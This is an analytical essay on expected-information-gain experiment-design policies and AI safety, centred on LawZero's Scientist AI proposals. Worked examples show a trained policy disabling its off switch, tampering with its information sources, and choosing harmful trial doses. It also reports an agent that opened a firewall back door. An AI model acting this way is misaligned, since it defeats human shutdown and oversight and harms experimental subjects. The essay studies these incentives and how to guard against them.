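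The EIG formula does not determine which actions a policy can take. A survey policy can only pick the next question, and the policy in the leak problem can only move a vehicle. The same objective could also train a policy that writes code and orders laboratory equipment.

Goal-directedness is harder to judge. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a goal-directed system breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine does this because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained to give high probability to the correct label does not, though it would acquire a preference if its designer gave one class twice the weight in training.

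EIG does not reward one answer over another. Swapping the labels of two boxes does not change it, and a high infection rate scores no better than a low one. But a policy trained on total EIG favours a working sensor over a broken one and, in the bioreactor, living microbes over starved ones. The policy acts to bring about these states of the environment, so by LawZero's definition it is goal-directed about the conditions for measurement, but not about what the measurement shows.

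Some design policies train on almost the same score as the classifier. In the method of Shen and colleagues, the reward is high when an inference network gives high probability to the true θ. The inference network can't change the history it receives, so it can improve the score only by giving better answers. The policy can improve the score by producing a different history, so training on it gives the policy a preference about the world that the inference network lacks.

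A sceptic can object that the distinction is only a matter of labels. A network that rates chess moves by quality is a classifier, but if someone always makes its top-rated move on a board, it plays chess. Only the name of the network's output has changed, from "classification" to "move". Similarly, a network that accurately estimates the total EIG following from each possible first step would rate the polarity test in the sensor example at a full bit, and anyone who always took its top-rated step would behave exactly like the trained policy.

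The objection is right that calling a network a predictor does not make it safe to obey, but this does not show that training makes no difference. Training an estimator for accuracy penalises it whenever it overrates an experiment, even if the overrating would lead someone to run a useful experiment. Training a policy on total EIG reinforces any choice that leads to informative histories. Both networks are imperfect, but their training shapes their errors differently, and only the policy's training favours choices because of their effects.

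### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero's safeguard against this pressure is *consequence invariance*. Fornasiere and colleagues require that neither the predictor nor any update to it depend on preferences anyone might have about the effects of its predictions. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning and objectives that, like planning, optimize expected future performance.

Training on total EIG breaks this rule because each update depends on a design's simulated results and on the later experiments the design makes possible. Training on one experiment at a time also breaks it, because a design's score is still a predicted effect of running it.

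*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* adds a mathematical version. It considers relabellings of the future that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, and requires training to treat a predictor and its relabelled copy alike. In one example, a number moves one step left or right at a time. The published prediction influences the direction, but the chance of moving right always stays between 1/4 and 3/4. Swapping left and right is a permitted relabelling. If a predictor respects this symmetry, any pull it exerts towards +5 has an equal mirror-image pull towards −5, so it cannot steer the number to +5 from every position. The paper acknowledges that the predictor can still steer the number to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged.

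The definition concerns predictors, so applying it to design policies is an extrapolation, but for these policies the difference between the paper's plain-language rule and its symmetry condition matters. Suppose a sensor works only at position 0. A policy that maximizes information would bring the number to 0, which the mirror symmetry would not rule out. No permitted relabelling turns a working sensor into a broken one either, because only the working sensor's readings depend on θ. The symmetry test therefore does not exclude the preference that EIG creates, even though the plain-language rule against rewarding consequences does. The paper leaves the exact relation between its rule and its symmetry condition for future work.

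The Scientist AI differs most from an EIG policy when two theories fit all past data equally well. An experiment on which the theories make opposite predictions has an EIG of one bit, so an EIG policy would choose it over any less informative one. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the Scientist AI instead averages over the two theories and has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world".

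### From seeking information to seeking control

Breaking LawZero's rule does not by itself make a policy dangerous. A policy that keeps microbes alive is doing its job. The argument that such behaviour could grow into something worse has four premises:

1. The objective scores histories, and histories depend on the world.
2. A policy that maximizes information over several experiments favours whatever makes later experiments informative.
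3. Given enough options, this includes staying in operation, acquiring resources and gaining access to places and data.
4. Training finds these options when they raise the score.

A variant of the box game shows how the premises combine. The policy has three turns and can ask one yes-or-no question per turn, each with a reliable answer worth one bit. After each turn, a supervisor switches the policy off permanently with probability 1/2. Instead of asking a question, the policy can spend a turn disabling the off switch, which teaches it nothing about the prize.

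| Plan | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Ask on every turn | 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 bits |
| Ask, disable the switch, ask | 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits |
| Disable the switch, ask, ask | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 bits |

The policy with the highest total EIG disables the shutdown switch first, even though it was not rewarded for staying on. The longer the horizon, the smaller the chance of shutdown needed to make disabling the switch worthwhile. With three turns, the chance of a shutdown after each turn must be above 38%. With 30 turns and at least 30 bits to learn, a chance of about 0.2% is enough.

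Each premise can fail, however. Histories in the world may not matter, because the usual rewards exist only in simulation. A deployed policy with fixed weights gets no reward for disabling a real switch. But if disabling a switch increased reward in training, the policy will still do it in deployment, just as the trained policy in the leak problem would still send a real vehicle towards a corner. The objection does rule out the danger that the policy learns new ways to gain reward after deployment.

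A policy that chooses each experiment only for its immediate information gain has no incentive to secure later ones. In the switch game, this myopic rule never disables the switch, and it loses only 0.25 bits as a result. The loss can be larger, as in the polarity example, where the myopic rule gained less than half of the available information. Myopia also helps only when each step is too small to contain a plan. If a single design can be "disable the switch, then ask two questions", the myopic rule picks it because it is worth two bits.

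A fixed menu of designs limits what a policy can do, even if it plans far ahead. For example, a policy that only chooses the sum of money and the delay in a questionnaire cannot acquire anything. Most policies in the experimental design literature are limited in this way. A menu can still contain harmful options that its author overlooked, such as a pump setting of zero in an ordinary list of feed rates. There is also a constant incentive to lengthen the menu, because adding options never reduces the expected information gain of the best policy.

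Training can reward an action only for effects that the simulator includes. If the simulator leaves out the supervisor, disabling the switch is a wasted turn, and the trained policy will not do it. This protection depends on the simulator's omissions, which can also do harm, as when a simulator leaves out that an instrument is destructive. Researchers have also begun to train language models to design experiments, and such a model may have learned about switches, supervisors and passwords from text, even if no simulator includes them.

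How reliably training finds such options is an empirical question. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* cites a December 2025 preprint in which Alibaba researchers reported that one of their AI agents had connected to an outside address, in effect opening a back door in the company's firewall. The case does not involve EIG, so it supports only the general claim that trained agents can act in ways their developers never intended. Some results suggest that training can miss such options. The agent that explored Montezuma's Revenge for novelty rarely saved its keys for the doors that mattered, though that result is from 2018.

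### Why the safety case for predictors does not carry over

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that its training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and a process with nothing to guide it towards such a rare pattern should almost never find it. The paper expresses this as a bound:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

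When randomly initialized predictors are grouped by similar training loss, R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise the dangerous fraction within a group. If R_shell is one in a million and C_bad is ten, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in 100,000. Neither number can be computed directly in practice. The paper argues that R_shell should be small because only a few of the ways a predictor can err fit together into the pattern that serious harm requires. It argues that C_bad should be small because the training signal carries no information about consequences.

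The switch game shows that this reasoning does not extend to a policy trained on total EIG, because the objective itself supplies the guidance that the reasoning assumes is missing. A policy must disable the switch in at least some runs to score above 1.75 bits, and in every run to score the full two bits. If disabling the switch counts as dangerous, the dangerous fraction among the best policies is one, and the bound is uninformative.

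LawZero does not claim that its safety proof covers EIG policies. The paper says its analysis does not cover training the predictor through its own interactions and their results. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise states that the safety case does not by itself cover more capable agentic systems built on the predictor. The proof therefore leaves open whether EIG policies are safe, though they might be for other reasons, such as a short menu of experiments.

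### When there is little left to learn

The total EIG of a policy that collects information about a discrete θ cannot exceed the entropy of the prior, whereas an agent that collects money can always collect more. This suggests that an information-seeking policy has no incentive to continue once it has learned θ. In the box game, for example, once the policy knows where the prize is, neither asking another question nor staying switched on has any value.

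The limit caps how much information the policy can gain but doesn't restrict how the policy gains it. A fourth turn would make the switch game easier, but it would also let the policy disable the switch and still ask all three questions. Disabling the switch would then be the better plan whenever there is any chance of a shutdown.

The limit on the possible gain does make the incentive easier to outweigh. If the chance of a shutdown is 1% after each turn, disabling the switch raises the expected gain from 2.97 to 3 bits. A penalty of just over 0.03 bits for disabling the switch would outweigh that increase. When the possible gain has no limit, no fixed penalty is sure to be enough.

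A policy with a noisy instrument never becomes certain of θ. Suppose θ is a single bit and each reading is wrong 10% of the time. Once one value has five more readings in its favour than the other, only 0.0003 bits of uncertainty remain. Further readings can still reduce that slightly, so unless the objective penalizes experiments, it gives the policy no incentive to stop.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an extreme case of this pursuit of residual certainty. An AI is given the task of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and the answer provides at most one bit of information. To find it, the AI converts the solar system into computing hardware, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. Bostrom also discussed a machine that has to make exactly a million paperclips. He pointed out that a sensible Bayesian agent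 never assigns zero probability to having failed, so it can always find a use for more checking.

Strictly speaking, EIG would not reward the AI in Bostrom's story. The formula assumes that the experimenter can work out every consequence of what she knows, and the truth or falsehood of the Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms of mathematics, so the AI lacks computation rather than data. The story applies better to rewards that depend on the accuracy of an inference network, since more computing power could improve the network. But a policy would need a way to obtain that power, and no design policy described so far has one.

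Two features of ordinary training also weaken a policy's incentive to pursue the last fraction of a bit. A policy trained for T experiments receives no reward for anything learned after the last experiment. And with 2,000 contrastive samples, sPCE cannot exceed 7.6 nats, so training hardly distinguishes a nearly certain policy from an even more certain one. Researchers regard this ceiling as a nuisance and did not design it as a safety measure. A better estimator would remove it.

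The limit is little comfort if θ is very broad. A θ that lists the contents of every box in a warehouse may hold thousands of bits. If θ is continuous, there may be no limit at all. Take a quantity with a normal prior, and measurements whose noise has the same variance as that prior. After n measurements the information gained is ½ log₂(1+n) bits:

| Measurements | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 bit |
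| 15 | 2 bits |
| 255 | 4 bits |
| 1,048,575 | 10 bits |

Each additional bit of information takes about four times as many measurements as the one before. More resources always help, but by less and less, so even a small penalty per measurement would make the policy stop early.

The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* distinguishes valuing truth because it helps with something else from valuing it for its own sake, as a child who loves dinosaurs does. People who need information for a decision often stop investigating once no likely result would change that decision. EIG has no such stopping point, because it counts a bit of information about a useless detail the same as a bit that would save a life. The experimenter can add a stopping point by choosing a θ no broader than the decision requires.

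### Reading a switch or forcing it

A policy's incentives depend as much on what θ refers to as on how broad it is. In another constructed example, a light switch is equally likely to be up or down. A policy can read the switch's position with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, or push the switch up without looking.

| Action | Information about the original position | Fall in uncertainty about the present position, starting from one bit |
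|---|---|---|
| Read the switch | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Force it up | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Forcing the switch is useless if the target is its position at the start, but it is the best possible action if the target is low final uncertainty about its current position, because the policy sets that position itself.

The two ways of writing EIG agree only when a design cannot change θ. In the log-ratio form, forcing the switch scores zero even if θ is the switch's current position, because the design already determines θ and the outcome adds no information. In the entropy form, forcing the switch scores one bit if the starting entropy is measured before the action. A programmer could change from one form to the other without noticing.

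Rewarding a policy for prediction could give it an incentive to change what it predicts. The method of Shen and colleagues can reward a policy for forecasting something like rainfall, which no experimental design can change. But if the same reward were used in a bioreactor to predict next week's number of microbes, the policy could do well by stopping the pump. The microbes would die, and their number would be very easy to predict.

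Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a definition that states the difference exactly. Draw an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Let U be the score under the best decision, and let X_d be the value that a variable X would have had under some other decision d. The policy has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if substituting that value, and leaving everything else as the actual decision made it, changes the expected score:

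$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

This can happen only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to the score.

The original position of the switch, θ, was settled before the policy acted, so no arrow leads to it from the decision. The policy therefore cannot have an incentive to control θ, whatever the probabilities in the model. When the score depends on certainty about the switch's present position, a path leads from the decision through that position to the score, and the policy raises its score by putting the switch in a known position.

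Defining θ as the switch's original position does not remove every incentive, though. The sensor reads the present position, which is still evidence about the original one. Suppose the policy decides to read the switch, but the switch takes the position it would have had if the policy had forced it up. The policy would treat the reading as genuine evidence of the original position, and its expected score would fall from 0.53 bits to −0.74. By the definition of Everitt and colleagues, the policy therefore has an incentive to leave the switch alone.

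The same incentive could lead the policy to stop other people from touching the switch. With two readings and no interference, it gains 0.74 bits about the original position. If a cleaner leaves the switch in a random position between the readings, the second reading adds nothing and the total is 0.53 bits. If the policy could lock the switch or keep the cleaner out without giving up either reading, it would gain an extra 0.21 bits. The policy therefore still has a reason to protect the evidence when it cannot affect the target, even though it no longer has a reason to make the answer easier to find.

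### Harm to the subjects of an experiment

EIG also doesn't measure what an experiment does to its subjects. Fornasiere and colleagues note that scientifically informative experiments in the real world can be harmful. Medical trials show how gaining information can conflict with avoiding harm.

Suppose a drug comes in eight dose levels, and the lowest harmful level, θ, is equally likely to be any of them. The most informative first dose is level 4, because it is as likely to harm the patient as not. Halving the remaining range each time finds θ with three patients and harms 1.5 of them on average. A cautious doctor would start at level 1 and go up one level at a time. This harms at most one patient, and 0.875 on average, but it takes 4.4 patients on average and sometimes seven.

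If the trial allows only three patients, the cautious method gains 1.55 bits and the halving method gains three, so a policy trained on total EIG will choose the halving method. If the trial allows seven patients, both methods gain three bits and score equally on the objective, so even a tiny penalty for harm would make the policy choose the cautious method. With three patients, the penalty has to outweigh the 1.45-bit difference, and someone has to decide how many bits to deduct for an injury.

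An experimenter can instead remove harmful designs from the options available to the policy, as an ethics committee does. Either way, the protection comes from outside EIG. Better estimates and longer planning would only help the policy find the most informative dose more reliably.

### Would a curious AI preserve humanity?

Elon Musk has argued that an AI that seeks to understand would have its own reason to protect people. When he launched his AI company, xAI, in 2023, he proposed making its AI "maximally curious" because "humanity is just much more interesting than not" and Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use. Scott Alexander quotes these remarks in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) and replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that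 this usually ends badly for the flies.

EIG partly supports Musk's argument. If θ includes facts about living people, killing them before studying them destroys evidence, just as forcing the switch before reading it does. But this reason to protect people ends once the policy has learned what θ covers, and it is not a reason to keep them happy or free.

Alexander describes several ways a curious AI might harm people. They depend on different meanings of curiosity, and EIG avoids some of these harms.

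| Scenario | Would EIG reward it? |
|---|---|
| The AI replaces people with random noise, which is more complex | No, because pure noise gives no information about θ |
| The AI empties the solar system, so that it knows every fact about it | No, if θ is how things were before; yes, if the reward is certainty about how things are now |
| Half of humanity suffers as a control group | Yes, if θ includes the effects of suffering |
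| The AI learns what it can about human flourishing and moves on | Yes, because further study of the same facts gains nothing |

The control group is a serious problem for Musk's argument because it is ordinary good practice. If an experimenter has 100 people and outcomes vary equally in both groups, she gets the most precise estimate of a treatment's effect by treating 50 of them, whether the treatment is a vitamin or an injury. The variance of the estimated difference is then 0.04 times the variance between individuals, compared with 0.11 times if she treats 90 or 10.

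A defender of Musk could answer that people never stop doing new things. If θ included the whole human future, there would always be more facts to learn, as with the machine that hands out an endless series of coins. This is a reason to keep people around, but only while they provide more information than other uses of the same resources. Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, doubts that they would. He expects a curious superintelligence to scan everyone, dispose of the originals as inconvenient, and study simulations.

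He also argues that nobody could build such an AI on purpose. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many different aims produce the same behaviour during training. An AI that explores jungles and distant moons might be trying to learn, or to become certain about the position of every atom. These two aims lead to different behaviour only once the AI has the power to empty the solar system. This difficulty is smaller for design policies, because their reward is an explicit formula instead of a judgement about what looks curious. However, a trained network only approximates the best policy under that formula, and only for histories like those in its simulations.

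Musk later presented the aim mainly as "truth-seeking", and the argument continued on those terms. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says the plan has already misfired. After xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk described Grok as "too eager to please and be manipulated". According to the supplement, he concluded that the problem was in the underlying model and proposed training new versions on cleaner data. His proposal addresses Grok's behaviour but not whether a truth-seeking AI would protect people.

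Grok's failure shows that instructing a language model to seek truth doesn't make it do so. It isn't evidence about maximizing EIG, because xAI instructed Grok in words, and there is no sign that anyone rewarded it for information gain. The supplement's other objection, which applies to EIG more directly, is that even an AI that did care about truth above all else would be lethal, since happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. How far this objection applies to a policy that maximizes EIG depends again on the breadth of θ and on the policy's options. A policy that asks 20 questions about money can get information only from people, and it has no means of replacing them.

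Alexander proposes teaching an AI to follow orders before giving it any grand goal. Musk could then order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. If the AI were made curious first, he would not have that control. The switch game supports this order, because a policy that loses information when someone stops it scores higher by preventing the stop.

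## Proposals for choosing informative experiments without building an agent

A policy that maximizes the total EIG of several experiments can have an incentive to protect its instruments or disable an off switch, because both can help it learn more. Researchers have proposed ways to get informative experiments without creating this incentive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* outlines a system that suggests experiments and leaves people to run them. Other researchers keep a policy that acts by itself but limit how far ahead it plans, which designs it can choose, or how much those designs can cost.

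### The experiment generator

Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle in which scientists form competing theories to explain their data, then run an experiment to distinguish between them, which adds new data. In their proposal, the Scientist AI assigns a probability to each theory given the data so far. The theories take the place of θ in the EIG formula.

A network called the experiment generator proposes the experiments. Training it requires a score for every proposal, and computing the EIG each time would mean simulating many combinations of theories and outcomes. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest training another network, an *information gain estimator*, to predict the EIG from a description of the experiment. A program creates each training example in four steps:

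1. Take an experiment ξ from an exploratory version of the current generator.
2. Draw a relevant theory θ from the Scientist AI's posterior.
3. Draw an outcome y from the Scientist AI's predictions, assuming that this theory is correct and that someone runs the experiment.
4. Compute log p(y|θ,ξ) − log p(y|ξ), and use the result as the number that the estimator should predict for ξ.

One of these numbers alone can be far from the EIG. For the noisy question about boxes 1 to 4, each number is either 0.85 or −2.32 bits. But a network trained to minimize squared error learns to predict their average, which is the EIG, 0.53 bits. The network can also apply what it learned from similar experiments to a new one.

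The estimator then supplies the reward for training the generator. People perform or simulate the experiments that the generator proposes, the results change the probabilities of the theories, and the cycle repeats. Leaving the experiments to people limits the system's options, and the argument that seeking information leads to seeking control depends on a system having many options. Bengio and colleagues also point out that most research concerns a single domain. A network that knows only that domain might be enough, which would also limit the system's knowledge.

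The idea is older than the Scientist AI. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) proposed a design policy driven by estimates of information gain, with drug and materials research as its main examples.

The generator and the estimator each learn from the other's output, so both can fail on the same kinds of experiment. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) describes this dependence in a similar arrangement, where the network that predicts scores learns from the candidates that the generator proposes, and the generator learns from those scores. If the generator never proposes a certain kind of experiment, the estimator may underrate it, and the scores then won't push the generator to propose it.

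The Scientist AI can also overlook theories. Bengio and colleagues compare its search to a visually impaired person trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They suggest giving it all existing human theories as candidates, though this cannot guarantee that it finds a better theory. If every candidate is wrong, its estimates of information gain are as unreliable as EIG under any other misspecified model.

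### Sampling instead of maximizing

The generator is a *GFlowNet* (generative flow network), a type of network that learns to draw objects such as molecules at random, with better ones more likely. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) describes the target of its training: the probability of producing an object should be proportional to its reward. If the reward R is information gain, then

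$$P(\xi) = \frac{R(\xi)}{\sum_{\xi'} R(\xi')}$$

Bengio and colleagues require only that the probability increase with the information gain, and exact proportionality is the simplest case.

Suppose 9,000 possible experiments are harmless and yield one bit each, while another 1,000 would do serious damage and yield three bits each. A maximizer always chooses a harmful experiment, while a sampler chooses one 25% of the time, because the harmful experiments account for 3,000 of the 12,000 bits. The sampler gains 1.5 bits on average and the maximizer gains three.

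The difference grows when someone screens the proposals. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the harmful experiments and lets all the harmless ones through, so that ten harmful experiments remain. The maximizer still chooses one of those ten every time, because they are the most informative experiments left. The sampler chooses one of them 0.33% of the time.

Training a sampler instead of a maximizer weakens the incentive to propose harmful experiments but doesn't remove it. Training a maximizer raises the probability of harmful experiments to 100%, while training a sampler raises it to 25% and then counteracts any further increase. The sampler is still trained to propose each harmful experiment three times as often as each harmless one. Even with the filter, there is a 28% chance that at least one of 100 proposals is harmful.

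How much sampling helps depends on how many of the options are harmful. In the switch game from the previous section, a policy can ask a question or disable its off switch on each of three turns, so seven of the eight possible plans disable the switch at some point. A policy that samples whole plans in proportion to their expected information disables the switch in 82% of runs.

The protection also weakens if someone makes the sampler favour high rewards more strongly. If probability is proportional to the cube of the information gain, the unfiltered sampler chooses a harmful experiment 75% of the time, and with the tenth power, more than 99.9% of the time. Anyone who wants more information per experiment has a reason to make this change. Bengio and colleagues note that such adjustments can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer, and warn that sampling highly probable plans might mimic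 reward maximization.

Sampling has another advantage when the model is wrong. In the earlier example with two instruments, a maximizer always chose the broken one over the crude but working one. A sampler would choose the working one 34% of the time (0.28 out of 0.81 predicted bits). That is less often than random choice would, but enough to get some real information.

These figures assume training has succeeded. According to *GFlowNet Foundations*, a sufficiently trained GFlowNet draws from every region of high reward, while a reinforcement learning method previously used to generate molecules tends to concentrate on one. But *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* reports that in practice GFlowNets often get stuck in the first high-reward regions they find. A generator stuck among the harmful experiments would propose them far more than 25% of the time.

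### Tampering with the sources of information

Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI that designs experiments might tamper with the sources of its information gain. A fabricated reading, like the faked answer in the box game, earns reward only if the model treats it as genuine or the estimator overestimates how informative the experiment is. But tampering can also earn reward by making more real evidence available, as disabling the off switch does.

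One remedy is to exclude tampering from the allowed experiments. This is easy if an experiment is just a list of temperatures and doses, since no such list can describe an attack on a computer. It is much harder if an experiment can be a page of instructions or a program, because someone then has to recognize tampering.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest having the AI predict results in a hypothetical world that excludes its own computation. In the switch game, the policy would then plan as though nobody could switch it off. By its calculation, asking three questions would yield three bits and disabling the switch first would yield only two, so it would ask a question on every turn. It would actually gain 1.75 bits on average, 0.25 less than if it had disabled the switch.

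This protects the AI's off switch but not other equipment. If the switch cuts power to the measuring instrument instead of the AI, disabling the switch is again the best plan, because the instrument is part of the hypothetical world. Bengio and colleagues expect the remedy to prevent unintended changes to the environment as well as to the AI's code, but in this case it would have to be combined with the exclusion of tampering.

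The hypothetical world must also be consistent with what the AI has learned. If it contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined (zero divided by zero), and any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues recommend rejecting questions whose premises are impossible, or very improbable if the answer could lead to harm.

Their last safeguard is to screen each proposed experiment for harm with the Scientist AI. The AI estimates the probability that the experiment violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and rejects the experiment if this probability is too high. A rule against harming participants, for example, might cover only physical injury or might also cover distress. The screen should be stricter when the estimate is uncertain. If the limit is 5% and the estimated risk is 2%, but the true figure could plausibly be 8%,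 a cautious screen rejects the experiment.

Screening loses the information the rejected experiments would have provided. In the example with 10,000 experiments, a perfect screen would reduce the sampler's average gain from 1.5 bits to 1, and the maximizer's from 3 bits to 1.

### The 2026 design and its critics

The system that Fornasiere and colleagues describe in LawZero's 2026 overview performs no experiments and has no drive to resolve uncertainty between rival theories. They add that users cannot give it such a drive. People run the experiments in the 2025 design too. The main difference is that the 2025 design includes a network trained to look for informative experiments.

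The 2026 design includes a generator that produces hypotheses, explanations and questions, and a neutral estimator that checks its output. Fornasiere and colleagues require only the estimator to be free of preferences. They do not hold the generator to their rule of consequence invariance, which a generator rewarded for information gain would break.

Fornasiere and colleagues do not explain why their account differs from the 2025 one. Theirs is a non-technical overview, so its omission of the experiment generator does not prove that LawZero has abandoned the idea. But it is hard to see how a system could include that generator if users have no way to make the system resolve uncertainty through experiments.

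Without the generator, scientists would mainly lose the automatic search for experiments. A scientist could still query the estimator for the probability of each outcome under each theory and calculate the EIG herself. For two theories and 20 yes-or-no experiments, this would take 40 queries. But an experiment with 30 factors, each set high or low, has more than a billion possible settings, so she would need a program to search them. If that program simply picked the setting with the highest EIG, it would reintroduce the maximizer.

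The user might also be unable to ask what an expert chemist would do in her position, because the public interface that Fornasiere and colleagues envisage would block questions about how agents behave.

Leaving a question open can also make the system less useful as a safety check. Suppose two equally probable theories disagree about a proposed action, with one predicting certain harm and the other none. The system averages them and reports a 50% chance of harm. A cautious screen would block the action until someone ran an experiment to settle the question.

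Critics of the Scientist AI argue that actively seeking information is the best way to do science, so laboratories that forbid their AI to do this will fall behind those that allow it. They also argue that a system cannot work out causes from observations alone.

For example, suppose two yes-or-no quantities, X and Y, have the same value 90% of the time, and each is "yes" half the time. Either X influences Y or Y influences X, with equal probability. Both theories predict the same observations, so observing more cases has an EIG of zero. But if an experimenter sets X herself, Y should match it 90% of the time if X influences Y and only 50% of the time if Y influences X. One such trial has an EIG of 0.15 bits.

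A defender of the Scientist AI can answer that someone has to intervene, but it does not have to be the AI. Old records include the results of many human experiments, and ordinary assumptions are enough to answer some causal questions. For example, if X always happens before Y, Y probably does not cause X. This defense is stronger for the 2025 design than for the 2026 one, because the 2025 design proposes interventions for people to carry out.

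The argument about speed is harder to answer. In the electric motor test described earlier, the policy has to choose a new voltage every 10 milliseconds. No person can review each choice at that speed, so any safeguard has to be in place before the policy starts.

### What different restrictions cost

The switch game and the sensor game, where the wiring may be reversed, show how much information is lost under different safeguards. Planning ahead leads to harmful preparation in the switch game and harmless preparation in the sensor game. The table gives the average information gained under different rules for choosing experiments.

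| Rule for choosing | How often it disables the switch | Information in the switch game | Information in the sensor game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize total EIG | Always | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Sample whole plans in proportion to EIG | 82% of runs | 1.49 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Choose each experiment for its own EIG | Never | 1.75 bits | 0.46 bits |
| Maximize total EIG, with a penalty of 0.3 bits for disabling the switch | Never | 1.75 bits | 1 bit |
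| Maximize total EIG, with disabling the switch off the menu | Never | 1.75 bits | 1 bit |

Choosing one experiment at a time does badly in the sensor game because it removes the incentive for harmless preparation as well as harmful preparation. The penalty and the restricted menu do not reduce performance in that game, but they remove only incentives that someone foresaw.

A broader θ can reduce the disadvantage of choosing one step at a time. If θ includes the state of the wiring, testing the wiring and reading the sensor each have an expected information gain of one bit at first, compared with 0.28 for the crude test. The one-step rule then selects both, and together they answer the original question. The Scientist AI's experiment generator could benefit too, since its reward covers a single experiment but its theories could include how the instruments work. However, it might also run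 experiments on details that nobody needs.

### Budgets and costs

Some limits on designs become known only when an experiment begins. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such cases, called COPEx. It starts with a policy trained without the limits (ALINE in the paper) and a network that estimates the posterior. Before each experiment, COPEx simulates possible outcomes and the designs it would choose in response, for a set number of steps ahead. It optimizes all these designs together within the limits, runs only the first, and plans again after observing the real result.

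Guo and colleagues tested COPEx on a task that asks participants to compare baskets of goods. Large changes from one question to the next could confuse a participant, so larger changes in the quantities used up more of a fixed budget. The figures below are sPCE estimates of the total EIG before the budget ran out.

| Method | Budget of 100 | Budget of 150 | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPEx, current step only | 5.26 | 6.12 | 10 s |
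| COPEx, one further step | 7.03 | 7.47 | 19 s |
| COPEx, three further steps | 6.36 | 6.94 | 29 s |
| Blau and colleagues' policy | 4.93 | 4.98 | 0.002 s |
| ALINE | 4.46 | 5.70 | 0.07 s |

Considering only the current step yielded 25% less information than looking one step further with the smaller budget, and 18% less with the larger one. Looking three steps ahead gave no further benefit. Guo and colleagues suggest that errors in the posterior network build up over the imagined steps. In a separate test, they found that the network's estimates drifted further from an accurate posterior at each step.

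Planning several steps ahead, rather than one, also helps more when the budget starts to affect choices early. In tests on learning an unknown function, planning three steps ahead gave the lowest errors when the budget allowed about 10 measurements. When it allowed about 20, one-step selection did about as well, because the budget affected only the last few choices.

A policy limited by a budget can still benefit from a larger one. Raising the budget from 100 to 150 increased the best score in the table by 0.44, although the confidence intervals overlap. If some design could enlarge the budget, a policy that planned ahead would have a reason to choose it. That cannot happen in this test, because no question about baskets can change the budget.

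A policy trained without limits on its designs can gain less information than the limits allow when they are imposed later. In a search for a hidden signal source, Guo and colleagues restricted how far the sensor could move between measurements. ALINE had trained without this restriction, so choosing only from the permitted positions produced histories unlike those it had trained on, and it searched inefficiently. COPEx gained more information at every limit they tested, and its lead grew as the limit tightened.

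Another option is to put a price on undesirable designs. In the tests on unknown functions, Guo and colleagues divided the expected gain by the cost:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{expected gain}}{1 + w \times \text{cost}}$$

Here w sets how much cost matters. In one test, a measurement cost about 0.05 near the edge of the area and 1.05 at its centre, which represented a hazard. With w equal to 1, a one-step rule prefers the centre once it offers about twice as much information as the edge. In an example run from Guo and colleagues, COPEx explored the edge first and then moved into the hazardous centre. The cost only delayed the visit, which may be fine if a measurement is expensive but not if it injures someone.

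### Learning within safe limits

Often nobody knows in advance which designs are dangerous. For example, an engineer studying how an engine behaves may not know which settings would overheat the exhaust. Conventional methods estimate the risk from earlier temperature readings, then choose the most informative setting whose estimated risk is below a limit such as 5%. In *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025) trained a network to make these choices without recalculating everything each time.

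Training uses artificial functions, one for the quantity of interest and another for safety. The policy starts with a few measurements from a central area that is probably safe, and its score for a whole run is

$$-\log p(y_{1:T}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \max\big(\gamma,\; P(\text{design } t \text{ is unsafe} \mid h_{t-1})\big)$$

The first term rewards results that are hard to predict. This would normally lead a policy to favor noisy experiments, but the noise in each artificial function has constant strength, so the least predictable results are also the most informative. The second term rewards safety until the estimated risk falls to γ, which Li and colleagues set at 0.05.

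With this setting, a design with an estimated risk of 5% or less gets 3.0 nats from the safety term, one with a 50% risk gets 0.7, and one that is certain to be unsafe gets nothing. Training can therefore favour a dangerous design if it adds at least 3.0 nats more to the rest of the score than a safe one. Conventional methods rule out such a design if they estimate its risk correctly.

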